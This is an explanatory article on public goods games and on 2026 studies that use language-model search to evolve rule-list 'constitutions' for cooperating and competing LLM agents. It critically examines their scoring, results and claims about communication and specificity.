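# Constitutional arms races among co-evolving language-model agents in public goods games

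## The public goods game and the idea of an evolving constitution

In a public goods game, several players each decide how much of their own money to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a fixed factor and divides it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. Economists and biologists use the game to model taxes, strikes, irrigation works and other joint efforts that people can benefit from without helping.

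Three 2026 studies with overlapping authors put language-model agents into games with this kind of conflict. Each agent's prompt contains a short list of rules to follow, called a "constitution". *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) evolved a single constitution for a cooperating group on a small simulated map. *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) split the agents into two factions and used an automated search to revise each faction's constitution in response to the other's. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules from such a search with rules that the agents proposed and voted on themselves. The agents in all three studies ran on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

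### What each player earns

Let N players each receive the same number of tokens at the start of a round, and let m, the multiplier, be the factor by which the pool grows. One player's earnings for the round are:

earnings = tokens kept + m × (total contributions) / N

Niranjani and colleagues give six agents ten tokens each per round and set the multiplier m at 1.5. If all six contribute everything, the pool of 60 tokens becomes 90 and each agent receives 15. If one agent keeps its ten tokens while the other five contribute theirs, the pool of 50 becomes 75 and each agent receives 12.5. The free-rider also has the ten it kept, for a total of 22.5. The same formula gives the rest of the table.

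| Agents contributing all ten tokens | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | – |
| 5 | 12.5 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 0 | – | 10 |

A free-rider always finishes ten tokens ahead of the contributors in its group. If four agents contribute, each gets back the ten tokens it put in. If only three do, each loses 2.5 tokens over the round.

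Each token contributed to the pool becomes m tokens, which are split equally among all N players, including the giver. Here m is 1.5 and N is 6, so each player receives a quarter of a token. The giver loses three quarters of a token overall, while the group gains half a token. Contributing is a loss for the giver whenever m is less than N and a gain for the group whenever m is greater than 1, so the game is a social dilemma when m is between 1 and N. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, use the same formula in a study of language models and draw the standard conclusion that, among players who care only about their own earnings, contributing nothing is the Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing course alone.

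Outside that range the conflict disappears. At m = 0.75 the pool shrinks, so six players who each contribute ten tokens get back only 7.5 each, and everyone does best by keeping their tokens. With six players and m above 6, a contributor gets back more than one token for each token given. Inside the range, the incentive to free-ride weakens as m rises. *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of six players with a dollar each and a pool that triples. Each dollar contributed then returns 50 cents to its giver, twice as much as at m = 1.5.

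### Punishment that costs the punisher

People at first contribute more than the equilibrium predicts. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) cites a survey of twelve earlier experiments in which average contributions began at 40 to 60 percent of the endowment. By the final period, 73 percent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing.

Fehr and Gächter tested whether punishment could stop contributions from declining. In 1996 they recruited 112 students in Zurich, put them in anonymous groups of four and gave each 20 tokens a period. Each token in the pool paid 0.4 tokens to every member, a multiplier of 1.6. Each participant played ten periods of the ordinary game and ten with an added punishment stage, and the order varied between participants. In the punishment stage, players saw what the others had contributed and could assign up to ten punishment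 points to any of them. Each point reduced the target's earnings for the period by a tenth. The punisher paid one token for one point, four tokens for three points and 30 for ten.

Some participants kept the same three partners throughout. Others joined a new random group every period, so that a punisher had almost no chance of profiting later from the target's better behaviour. A purely selfish player would never pay to punish and would expect nobody else to, which means that the second stage should have made no difference to contributions. It made a large one:

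| Average contribution (out of 20 tokens) | Without punishment, all periods | With punishment, all periods | Without punishment, last period | With punishment, last period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group every period | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed group | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the fixed groups, 82.5 percent of participants gave all 20 tokens in the last period with punishment, while 53 percent of the same people gave nothing in the last period without it. Penalties grew with the shortfall, and fixed-group members who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 penalty points on average. When fixed-group members who had kept some tokens were punished, they gave more in the next period 89 percent of the time.

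Punishment points cost both the punisher and the punished money, and in the early periods groups earned less with the punishment stage than without it. The fixed groups earned more with it from the fourth period on, and about 20 percent more by the tenth. The reshuffled groups earned more only in the last two periods.

The language-model games use the same device with simpler prices. In the version of Niranjani and colleagues, a player may spend one to three tokens on punishing another, and each token destroys three of the target's. A lone free-rider gains 7.5 tokens by withholding its ten (22.5 instead of 15), so three punishment tokens, which destroy nine of its tokens, make free-riding unprofitable. If all five contributors spend one token each, the free-rider drops from 22.5 to 7.5 and each contributor from 12.5 to 11.5.

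Suppose one of the five leaves the punishing to the other four. The free-rider still loses twelve tokens and still has reason to start contributing, but the abstainer keeps 12.5 tokens while each punisher keeps 11.5. Deterrence is therefore itself a public good. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, use the term "second-order free-riders" for players who contribute but do not punish. These players earn more than punishers do, so any process that favours higher earnings will reduce the number of punishers and weaken the threat that sustains contributions. A further penalty for failing to punish only moves the problem up a level, because somebody has to pay to impose that penalty too.

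Punishment is less selfless when the group stays together. Sigmund (2007) points out that when players never meet again, a reformed defector's later contributions benefit only other people. In a fixed group, the punisher benefits too. If an agent acting alone spends three tokens on punishment and permanently converts a free-rider, it gains 2.5 tokens in every later round and recovers its spending after two rounds. The other four contributors gain the same amount without paying for the punishment.

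Henrich and Boyd's solution is imitation of the majority. In their model, people copy successful neighbours but also, with a strength between 0 and 1, whatever behaviour is most common. Contributions can last without punishment only if that strength exceeds 0.5, which Henrich and Boyd consider very unlikely. Punishment can last even if the strength is tiny, because when nearly everyone contributes, there is hardly anyone to punish and punishers earn barely less than the rest. The threshold is roughly the error rate times the cost of punishing, divided by the cost of being punished. If people make mistakes one time in twenty and punishment has the one-to-three cost ratio above, the threshold is less than 0.02.

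A shared constitution can commit every agent to punishing free riders, not just a majority. If six agents all obey the same instruction to punish, none of them leaves the job to the others. The process that writes the instruction then has to solve the second-order free-rider problem.

This mechanism can enforce behaviour whether or not it is useful, a point Boyd and Richerson (1992) made in the title of their paper, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. In the six-agent game at m = 0.75, the pool destroys a quarter of whatever goes in. If every agent contributes all ten tokens and spends one token punishing anyone who does not, each earns 7.5 a round, although each would earn ten if everybody stopped contributing. An agent that stops alone collects 16.25 but loses 15 to punishment and ends with 1.25, so nobody stops. Niranjani and colleagues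 ran an evolved constitution at this multiplier. Punishment can also land on the wrong people. Even in Zurich, some points went to participants who had given more than the average, and a questionnaire afterwards identified revenge and the wish to out-earn the others among the possible reasons.

Language models may not punish as students do. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had groups of seven agents choose each round between a pool with sanctions and a pool without, and gave them no norms to follow. In the human experiment they adapted, participants gave 1.66 punishments for every reward. None of the nine model configurations exceeded 0.88 punishments per reward, and GPT-4o's figure rounds to zero. Contributions ranged from 18.7 tokens out of 20 for Llama-3.3-70B down to 5.4 for o1-mini. Those models are now old, and the results may not hold for newer ones, but they suggest that a written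 order to punish can require something a model would seldom do unprompted, and that the choice of model can matter a great deal.

### When players can leave

Punishment works only if players can identify the offender. Hauert and colleagues modelled a remedy that doesn't require this. Their population contains contributors, free-riders and "loners", who decline to play and take a small fixed income. Loners earn more than players in a group of free-riders but less than players in a group of contributors.

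When most people contribute, free-riding earns the most and spreads. When free-riders dominate, staying out earns more, so loners spread. Once most people are loners, the few who still play meet in small groups. EvoLudo's explainer *Volunteering in Public Goods games* shows that the dilemma eases when a group has fewer members than the multiplier. This is the condition derived above, m/N > 1, under which each token returns more than one token to its giver. Contributors then recover, and the cycle repeats, as in rock-paper-scissors.

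Free-riders earn more than contributors in every mixed group, even during the recovery. Contributors catch up because more of them are in groups with many contributors. Hauert and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of ten and a multiplier of 5. In a group with eight contributors, each contributor nets $3 and each free-rider nets $4. In a group with two contributors, each contributor nets nothing and each free-rider nets $1. Across both groups, the average contributor makes $2.40 and the average free-rider makes $1.60.

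With a multiplier above 2, the cycles in the basic model never die out, and average earnings over time equal the loners' fixed income. The players end up no better off than if there had been no game, which is why the title refers to the Red Queen, who has to run to stay where she is. According to EvoLudo, Semmann and colleagues confirmed the oscillations experimentally in 2003. Neither of the constitution studies that use a public goods game lets agents opt out for a safe income, so this cycle cannot arise in them. The model still shows that strategies can keep adapting to one another without making the players better off.

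### A constitution in a prompt

Kumar and colleagues define a constitution as a set of natural-language rules, each with a short name, some guidance and a priority. When several rules apply, the agent should follow the one with the highest priority. For instance, the cooperative faction in the two-faction study starts with five rules. The top rule is to contribute at least 60 percent each round. The second is to give less if the group average drops below 30 percent, and the third is to punish anyone who has given under 10 percent for two rounds or more.

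Even a list this short can be ambiguous when written in plain language. Read strictly, the top rule applies in every round and always takes priority, so the reduction could never happen. But a language model may well treat the reduction as an exception to the top rule. A constitution's effect therefore depends partly on the model that interprets it.

The name comes from Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, in which written principles guide a model's training. As Kumar and colleagues summarise it, developers first train a model on model-generated critiques, then apply reinforcement learning with feedback from an AI. The principles thus shape the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In the evolution studies, the weights stay fixed. The agents read the rules when they decide, so an edit to the text takes effect in the next game.

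Because a constitution is text in the model's prompt, it is easy to change, which helps a search that has to try many versions. The rules are weaker in one respect, because they have only as much force as the model's tendency to follow its prompt. Using prompt text also isolates the effect of the constitution. In the two-faction public goods game, the starting constitutions alone turn three copies of the model into cooperators and three into free-riders.

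Kumar and colleagues also object to using Constitutional AI as a guide for groups. They argue that it assumes principles written for a single assistant will carry over to many agents with conflicting interests, and that an instruction such as "be helpful" gives an agent little guidance when it must choose between its own survival and the group's output.

### Letting a language model edit the rules

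Evolutionary search improves a constitution, here a list of rules, by repeated variation and selection. Agents first play a few simulated games under a starting constitution, and a formula turns the record of each game into a score. The program then picks one of the constitutions tried so far, usually a high-scoring one, and has a language model modify it. Agents play under the new version, and if it scores well, it is added to the pool of constitutions that can be modified later. The process repeats for a set number of rounds.

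The language model that proposes the edits is called the mutation operator. It replaces the random changes used in older evolutionary algorithms, which would almost always turn an English sentence into nonsense. A language model can add "unless two players gave nothing last round" to a rule about contributions and leave the text readable.

Kumar and colleagues trace the technique to FunSearch, which evolved programs that set a new record on the cap set problem in mathematics, and to AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's extension of the idea to algorithm design. The constitution studies use OpenEvolve, an open-source implementation with two ways to keep the search from settling too early on one kind of answer. MAP-Elites sorts candidates into a grid by features such as the complexity of the rules and keeps the best one in each cell, so a short constitution can survive even if some longer ones score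 higher. Islands are separate populations that evolve independently and occasionally exchange their best members.

The formal aim is to find the constitution with the highest expected score. Agents choose their moves with some randomness, so the same constitution produces different games. The researchers therefore estimate each candidate's expected score by averaging over K games, where K is only 2 in most of these searches.

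The search raises a "stability score" rather than the agents' tokens. In all three studies, this score adds productivity and survival and subtracts conflict, each with its own weight. In the public goods game, productivity measures how full the pool is, so rules that fill the pool can score well even when they make everyone poorer, as at m = 0.75.

### Two constitutions that answer each other

When the search evolves a constitution for a single cooperating group, the game, the agents and the score stay the same. With two factions, the best constitution for each side depends on the other's, which keeps changing. Kumar and colleagues call the factions Blue, which starts with cooperative rules, and Red, which starts with free-riding or hostile ones. In each generation, the search first revises Blue's constitution against Red's latest, then revises Red's against Blue's new one. In theory, each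 revision is the best possible response to the opponent's current rules, but the search approximates this with a single step, so each side moves towards a better response with no guarantee of reaching the best.

This is co-evolution, because the best rules for one side depend on the other side's rules. In the ten-token game, for example, a Red agent earns most by giving nothing if Blue never punishes. But if three Blue agents each spend a token to punish anyone who gives fewer than four, a Red agent does best to give exactly four, which costs it three tokens net and avoids a loss of nine. Blue then has a reason to raise the threshold, because every further token from a Red agent adds a quarter of a token to each Blue agent's earnings. If Blue raises it, Red agents that still give four are punished.

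An arms race is a series of such answers in which each side's improvement puts pressure on the other. It may escalate for a long time, cycle as Hauert's populations do, or settle on a pair of constitutions where neither side can do better by changing its own. It may also never start. If Red's score depends only on what Red achieves for itself, the search gains nothing from rules that hurt Blue, and the two factions improve side by side even though they look like opponents. Kumar and colleagues regard the public goods game as a natural setting for an arms race because the common pool links the factions' earnings, but the scoring formula determines whether their scores are linked too.

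## Evolving one constitution for a cooperating group

Before setting two factions against each other, Kumar and colleagues evolved a single constitution for six agents working on shared projects. The agents walk around a small map collecting building materials rather than playing a public goods game. Private and common interests clash because the least productive agent drops out every ten turns. The two-faction study reuses the best constitution from this search, C*.

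### The map and the Overseer

The map is a 6 × 6 grid of tiles, and a game lasts 40 turns. Three agents form the Shelter team, whose project needs 150 units of wood. The other three form the Market team, whose project needs 120 units of stone and 30 gems. An agent sees only its own tile and the eight around it. Each turn it takes one action, which can be moving one tile, gathering a unit, depositing what it is carrying, giving resources away, sending a message, attacking, stealing or resting. An attack eliminates its target 25 percent of the time, and a theft succeeds 40 percent of the time.

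At turns 10, 20, 30 and 40, the Overseer, a fixed part of the simulation, removes whichever agent has deposited the least so far. Only rank matters, so an agent can save itself by working harder or by holding another agent back.

At the end the program computes the stability score:

S = 0.5 × P + 0.3 × V − 0.2 × C, or zero if the result is negative

Productivity (P) is the average completion of the two projects. Survival (V) is the share of the six agents still alive. Conflict (C) is the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, capped at 1.

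The Overseer always removes four agents, so V cannot exceed 2/6 and adds at most 0.1 to the score. Two finished projects and no violence give 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, the highest possible score. If no agent attacks or steals, the formula reduces to 0.1 + 0.5 × P. Once the search has found peaceful rules, only depositing more material can raise the score.

### How the search ran

The search started from a hostile "zero-sum" constitution with three rules: attack or steal from the other team, hoard resources, and put your own survival first. Three islands, each with a population of ten constitutions, evolved in parallel for 30 iterations, and each island produced and tested one revision per iteration. The program selected the constitutions to revise, called parents, in three ways. It drew 30 percent from the elite, 60 percent from the rest with a preference for high scores, and 10 percent at random.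 GPT-OSS-120B received the parent's score, productivity and conflict rate and rewrote its rules. Six agents then played two full games under the new constitution (K = 2).

Every fifth iteration, the program copied the two best constitutions on each island to the next island in a ring. Thirty iterations on three islands make 90 revisions and 180 games, which cost between $50 and $100.

Each island stored its constitutions in a MAP-Elites grid, where a revision has to beat only the constitution currently in its cell. *Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites* (Alvarez, Dahlskog and colleagues, 2020) explains that the revision's own features determine its cell, regardless of where its parent came from.

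Kumar and colleagues used an 8 × 8 grid whose axes are the number of rules and, oddly, the score itself. A four-rule constitution that scores 0.25 therefore never competes with one that scores 0.50, because they sit in different cells. This keeps weak constitutions available as parents. It does less to preserve variety of strategy, since two constitutions of the same length and similar score compete for one cell even if they recommend opposite things.

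### From sabotage to C*

The best score rose in a few jumps:

| Iteration | Best score | Productivity | Social actions | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 2% | 7% | Hostile starting rules |
| 1 | 0.104 | 9% | 44% | Cooperative gathering |
| 4 | 0.147 | 9% | 29% | No aggression |
| 11 | 0.254 | 31% | 33% | More of the same strategy |
| 18 | 0.517 | 83% | 25% | Heading for the scarcest resource |
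| 23 | 0.577 | 95% | 0.4% | Depositing before anything else |

The leap at iteration 18 happened on one island and the final improvement on another. The islands had exchanged constitutions in between, so the final improvement may have built on the earlier leap.

The constitution from iteration 23 is C*. Its seven rules, in order of priority, are:

1. **Deposit First.** If you are carrying something your team needs, deposit it now. Do not move or gather this turn.
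2. **Survival Focus.** Keep your deposits above those of your lowest teammate.
3. **Gather & Deposit.** If you have nothing to deposit and are standing on a needed resource, gather it. Shelter takes wood; Market takes stone, then gems.
4. **Dynamic Targeting.** Move towards the resource your team is shortest of, and leave a tile to an ally who is already heading for it.
5. **Share Resources.** Give any surplus to nearby teammates.
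6. **Report Rich Cluster.** Broadcast only from a tile with two or more needed units.
7. **Conflict Avoidance.** Do not attack or steal unless somebody has attacked you this turn.

Some of these rules have less effect than their names suggest. Survival Focus cannot raise the survival rate, because the Overseer removes four agents whatever they do. Report Rich Cluster is hardly a restriction, since wood and stone tiles start with three to seven units. The priority order keeps agents quiet instead, because an agent on a rich tile will usually be depositing under the first rule or gathering under the third.

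Kumar and colleagues give Deposit First the most attention, but the step that introduced it added the final 0.06 to the score, while the step credited to Dynamic Targeting added 0.26. These attributions are rough because each revision could change several rules at once.

### How good is it?

Kumar and colleagues compared C* with three fixed constitutions, running ten games with each. One was the zero-sum list. Another, based on Anthropic's principles, had the rules "Be Helpful", "Be Harmless" and "Be Honest" (HHH). The third was a five-rule constitution that Claude 4.5 Opus wrote in a single attempt.

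| Constitution | Score | Productivity | Survival | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | 0.000 | 26% | 0% | 100% |
| HHH | 0.249 | 30% | 33% | 0% |
| Claude's design | 0.332 | 51% | 33% | 9% |
| C* | 0.556 | 91% | 33% | 0% |

C* reaches 93 percent of the ceiling. It matches or beats each rival on every component, so it would rank first under any positive weights. Its productivity is three times that of HHH, but its overall score is only 123 percent higher because both scores include the same 0.1 for survival.

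Even so, none of the ten games met the study's definition of success, which requires both projects to be complete and each team to have at least one survivor. The best game scored 0.570, which means productivity of about 94 percent.

The 0.577 from the search is a little high, probably because of luck, since it was the highest of some ninety two-game averages. Kumar and colleagues include those two games in the ten. If they averaged 0.577, the eight new games averaged 0.551, which is a small drop. However, the published range for the ten games, 0.550 to 0.570, cannot include two games that average 0.577, so one of the figures must be wrong.

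A larger discrepancy is that the reported productivity of 91 percent is impossible under the published specification. After the Overseer's removals, the six agents have 180 turns between them (60, 50, 40 and 30 in successive blocks of ten). If each gathering action yields one unit, as specified, they could collect at most 180 of the 300 units required, even if they spent no turns moving or depositing. The published count of 15.3 gathers per agent makes about 92 per game, so each would have to yield roughly three units. The simulation evidently differed from its description. The ranking of the constitutions can still hold if they all ran on the same code, but the absolute figures deserve some caution.

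The study also has no run without a constitution. Niranjani and colleagues later included one in an 80-turn version of the game, where agents with no rules completed about 62 percent of the projects. Those agents had twice as many turns, so the figure isn't directly comparable with HHH's 30 percent, but HHH could have been worse than having no constitution.

### The same search, run again

Kumar and colleagues ran the search three more times with a single island, and the best scores from these runs were 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536. Two searches with three islands reached 0.577 and 0.530. The researchers conclude that separate populations help the search escape dead ends.

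A three-island search also tests three times as many constitutions per iteration, so it is fairer to compare one with the best of three single-island searches, which scored 0.536, between the two three-island results. One point in favour of islands is that the three-island search that reached 0.530 stopped after 11 iterations, having played about as many games as one full single-island search. Five searches are too few to establish whether islands help.

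With the same model, game and score, a single-island search can end near the ceiling or at the level of HHH. Under the rules from the search that ended at 0.255, 65 percent of agents' actions were social and 25 percent were work, almost exactly the HHH pattern. Evolution does not reliably produce rules that limit talking, even in this game, where talking less is better.

### Does less communication work better?

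Social actions made up 62.2 percent of agents' actions under HHH and 0.9 percent under C*. Kumar and colleagues call this their most counter-intuitive finding. They argue that agents who share specific rules can predict one another and so have less need to communicate. For example, an agent that sees a teammate carrying wood can predict, without a message, that the teammate is about to deposit it.

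A simpler explanation is that agents get one action per turn, so every message takes up a turn they could have spent working. In a game with 180 agent-turns, the HHH percentages come to about 112 social actions and 45 productive ones, compared with one or two social actions and about 151 productive ones under C*.

These figures allow a rough test of the two explanations. If predictability improved coordination, each working turn should achieve more under C*. Dividing productivity by the share of actions spent working gives:

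| Constitution | Productive actions | Social actions | Productivity | Productivity ÷ productive actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 24.8% | 62.2% | 30% | 1.2 |
| Claude's design | 36.7% | 54.7% | 51% | 1.4 |
| C* | 84.1% | 0.9% | 91% | 1.1 |

Agents achieved no more per working turn under C* than under the other two, so the extra working time accounts for the whole gap. Agents who gather more also exhaust the nearest tiles sooner, which could mask a benefit from better coordination, but there is no evidence of such a benefit in these numbers.

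The agents were also following instructions. HHH instructs them to share accurate information about where resources are, and Claude's second rule is to use broadcasts and private messages. C* discourages both. "Social" is also a loose label, because it includes giving resources to a teammate.

The search record supports the same conclusion. Most of the improvement in productivity came before social actions fell sharply. Between iterations 11 and 18, productivity rose from 31 to 83 percent while social actions fell only from 33 to 25 percent. Productivity rose another 12 points as social actions later fell to 0.4 percent.

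Niranjani and colleagues changed the setup so that agents could send a message and take a physical action in the same turn. A constitution with almost the same seven rules still raised productivity from 62 percent without rules to 92 percent. Saving turns on messages cannot explain that gain, so the rules must also have directed the work better.

In other games, whether talking helps depends on what agents need to settle. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four different models play Stag Hunt, where everyone does best if all cooperate but a lone cooperator loses out. Letting each player send one word beforehand raised cooperation from 0 to 96.7 percent. In a public goods game with punishment and a multiplier of 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 percent of the endowment but cut average payoffs from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. Madmoun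 and Lahlou attribute the lower payoffs to exploitation and punishment of players who announced cooperation.

*TextCraft* (Artiles, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect. In its two-against-two strategy game, a team with a chat channel played a silent team made up of the same two models. With chat, a mid-ranked pair won 15 games and lost 8, while the strongest pair, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, lost 18 of 24. On one map, the strongest pair agreed in all eight games to save up for an expansion, fell behind in soldiers and lost every time. Artiles and colleagues replayed three of those games, editing 16 messages so that the partner objected to the plan. The chatting team won all three, so chat had been harmful because the models agreed on a bad plan.

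Coordination overhead can also affect performance. In *COOP²* (2026), a team of three GPT-5.4 agents scored 809.0 in a survival game when the agents worked independently and 266.8 when they coordinated through a central agent. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), sending more messages did not increase reward, and most messages were status reports to a lead agent that received each worker's results anyway.

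### Specific rules, or rules fitted to one game?

Kumar and colleagues see the result as support for their objection to abstract principles such as "Be Helpful". They argue that concrete rules such as "Deposit First" work better because an agent can carry them out directly. Scores did vary more from game to game under HHH than under C* (standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.008).

But C* and HHH differ in much more than specificity. C* was selected from some ninety revisions by the same score that later ranked it, while HHH never received any feedback. Claude had one attempt. Kumar and colleagues describe it as knowing the objective, but their published prompt explains the game without giving the scoring formula. The prompt also limits agents to carrying one unit at a time, while the specification sets no limit.

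The preference for specific rules came from the revision prompt as well as from selection. The prompt given to GPT-OSS-120B included the questions "Are rules specific enough?" and "Are agents wasting turns?" Specificity also doesn't help if the instruction is bad. The zero-sum constitution scored zero, although its rule "Attack or steal from the opposing team whenever possible" is as easy to carry out as "Deposit First".

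Artiles and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, in which a stronger model wrote strategy handbooks for Claude Haiku 4.5, a weak player. Haiku won none of its games against Claude Sonnet 5 with a handbook based only on the game's rules, but won 50 percent with handbooks based on its own past games. The rules-based handbook was full of hedged advice, such as expanding "only when rich and secure", while the others laid out one concrete plan. Artiles and colleagues infer that weaker models do better with a specific plan than with broad advice they have to interpret. That supports part of Kumar and colleagues' claim, although the successful handbooks also drew on past games.

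Their other results show how much the plan has to fit the opponent. GPT-5.6 Luna won 79 percent of its games against a panel of eight models after learning from a bot that built only soldiers, but 29 percent after learning from one that built only marauders, another type of unit. Both handbooks gave concrete advice, but the second prepared Luna for an army that few opponents built. Haiku's handbooks never produced a win against Claude Opus 5, which changed its play in response.

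C* is just as closely fitted to its game. Its agents deposited materials an average of 1.1 turns after gathering them, which leaves almost no time to walk, so the game apparently accepted deposits from almost anywhere. Where agents have to carry materials to a building site, a literal reading of Deposit First would leave them standing still, holding materials they couldn't deposit. Niranjani and colleagues instructed their agents to walk to the site, and nearly the same rule still worked, so the model may not have applied the ban on moving literally. Their public goods rules, however, were tuned at m = 1.5 and did worst of the three methods at m = 0.75.

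Kumar and colleagues acknowledge in their two-faction study that they had previously tested C* in only one environment and against fixed baselines. In that study, they tested it against an evolving hostile faction, and it kept its lead.

General principles are meant for situations that nobody wrote a rule for. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai et al., 2023) reports that the largest models trained on a single broad principle became harmless assistants across many situations, while longer lists of principles gave finer control over particular harms. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude makes a similar trade-off. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), the constitution describes clear rules as predictable but states that they "fail to anticipate every situation" and can lead to bad outcomes when followed rigidly. A 40-turn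 game with fixed rules and one score contains few unanticipated situations. A fair test would give abstract and specific constitutions the same search budget, then change the game and run both again.

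## Two constitutions evolved against each other

The search that produced C* used a single group of agents with no opponent trying to beat their rules. In their May 2026 study, Kumar and colleagues added an adaptive opponent, both in a public goods game and on a larger version of the grid map. In the public goods game, Blue started well ahead, but after 30 rounds of revision the two factions had almost the same score.

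### The alternating search

Each generation g runs as follows:

1. Revise Blue's constitution, testing it in games against Red's constitution from generation g − 1.
2. Revise Red's constitution, testing it against the Blue constitution from step 1.
3. Play K games between the two new constitutions and average each faction's score.
4. Record both constitutions and both scores.

The formal definition is more demanding. If C_B(g) and C_R(g) are the two constitutions in generation g, and S_B and S_R are the factions' stability scores, then:

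C_B(g) = the constitution with the highest expected S_B against C_R(g − 1)

C_R(g) = the constitution with the highest expected S_R against C_B(g)

Finding either one would require searching every possible list of English rules, so the program instead takes a single OpenEvolve step with two test games (K = 2).

Niranjani and colleagues show an example of the file that the model edits. It is a short piece of Python with two marker comments, and the model may change only what is between them. It can reword a clause or replace the whole list.

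The two-faction search was smaller than the search for C*. It kept six constitutions per faction on one island, rather than ten on each of three islands. If each step tests one revision per faction, as in the pseudocode Kumar and colleagues published with their first study, each faction gets 30 revisions in a full run, a third as many as C* had. With two games for each revision and two more per step for the record, a full run takes 180 games.

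Red's constitution is always revised after Blue's. In the recorded games, Red therefore uses a constitution revised against Blue's current one, while Blue's was revised against Red's previous one, which should favour Red slightly. Stored scores can also go out of date, because a Blue constitution from generation 5 earned its score against the Red constitution of that time. Neither the algorithm nor the published settings mention retesting old constitutions when the opponent changes.

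A player tested only against its latest opponent can forget how to handle earlier ones, and play can go round in circles. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), a separate team at MIT and the company Sakana AI, measured this in *Digital Red Queen* using Core War, a game in which small programs fight for control of a simulated computer. A language model wrote each new program to beat earlier winners. When new programs competed against as many as ten past winners instead of only the latest, the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles fell by 77 percent. Programs evolved against a single opponent were also narrow, on average beating or tying only 28 percent of 294 programs written by people.

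The public goods study reports no games between late and early constitutions, so we don't know whether Blue's final rules still work against the free-riders it started with.

### The game

Three Blue and three Red agents each start with 100 units of wealth and play 20 rounds with a multiplier of 1.5. In a round, an agent can contribute any share of its wealth, punish another agent, broadcast a message or rest. Each unit of damage costs the punisher 0.3 units. If an agent can take only one of these actions per round, as the description suggests, an agent that punishes contributes nothing that round.

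Blue's starting rules set a minimum contribution of 60 percent, while Red's set a maximum of 15 percent. If Blue agents give their minimum and Red agents give their maximum in the first round, the pool of 225 grows to 337.5 and pays 56.25 to each agent. Blue agents end the round with 96.25 and Red agents with 141.25.

Blue can make this unprofitable at fairly low cost. A Red agent that keeps its 100 units instead of contributing them gains 75, because it would have got back only a quarter of its contribution. To cancel that gain, Blue has to inflict 75 units of damage, which costs 22.5 units, or 7.5 for each Blue agent.

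Agents start with 100 and contribute a share of what they hold, so wealth apparently carries over from round to round. In Niranjani and colleagues' version, agents instead receive ten new tokens each round and can contribute only those. Carrying wealth over weakens the temptation to free-ride, because money contributed early can keep growing after it reaches other players.

If the other five agents contribute everything they have in every round, an agent that gives one unit with four rounds left gets 0.25 back immediately. The other five receive 1.25 units between them and put it all back into the pool, which returns 0.31, 0.39 and 0.49 to the giver in the remaining rounds. The giver gets back 1.44 units in total, more than it gave. With three rounds left, it would get back only 0.95. A selfish agent in this group does best to contribute everything for 17 rounds and keep everything for the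 last three. If the others give only 15 percent of their wealth each round, an agent gets back more than it gives only with 14 or more rounds left.

In the main run, however, the search maximised each faction's stability score rather than its wealth. The conflict part of that score now counts free-riding inside the faction.

### Thirty generations

Kumar and colleagues divide the run into five phases and give the scores at the start and end of each:

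| Phase | Generation | Blue | Red | Blue's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early climb | 1 | 0.370 | 0.177 | 0.193 |
| | 5 | 0.609 | 0.398 | 0.211 |
| Blue leads | 6 | 0.674 | 0.353 | 0.321 |
| | 10 | 0.782 | 0.441 | 0.341 |
| Red catches up | 11 | 0.742 | 0.473 | 0.269 |
| | 15 | 0.792 | 0.541 | 0.251 |
| Convergence | 16 | 0.770 | 0.720 | 0.050 |
| | 20 | 0.792 | 0.797 | −0.005 |
| Plateau | 21 | 0.767 | 0.750 | 0.017 |
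| | 30 | 0.777 | 0.782 | −0.005 |

According to the algorithm, the program records scores only after revising both constitutions. The generation 1 scores are therefore for the first revisions, and the study gives no score for the starting rules.

Kumar and colleagues report that Red caught up in generation 18, but most of its progress came between generations 15 and 16. Red gained 0.179 in that step, more than in the previous ten generations combined. A single new Red constitution may explain the jump, which would make it the most interesting one in the run to read.

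Blue had reached its final level by generation 10, when Red was still at 0.441. After that, Blue's score varied between about 0.74 and 0.79 while Red's rose by more than 0.3. Red's improvement didn't help Blue much, but it also did Blue almost no harm, which is odd for an arms race.

Kumar and colleagues call the result a "stable near-parity equilibrium", but near-equal scores do not establish an equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing its rules. Scores stayed flat over the last ten generations, which shows that a search making one attempt at a time had stopped finding improvements. A stronger test would hold one faction's final constitution fixed, run a long search for a better reply, and then repeat this with the factions swapped. The study reports no such test for this game.

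### Did punishment make Red contribute?

Kumar and colleagues attribute the convergence to the shared pool. In their account, Red has to discover that it must contribute something to avoid Blue's punishment, and Blue that high contributions depend on punishment. They consider the plateau consistent with the high contributions that Fehr and Gächter observed when people could punish, though they note that the score does not measure contributions directly.

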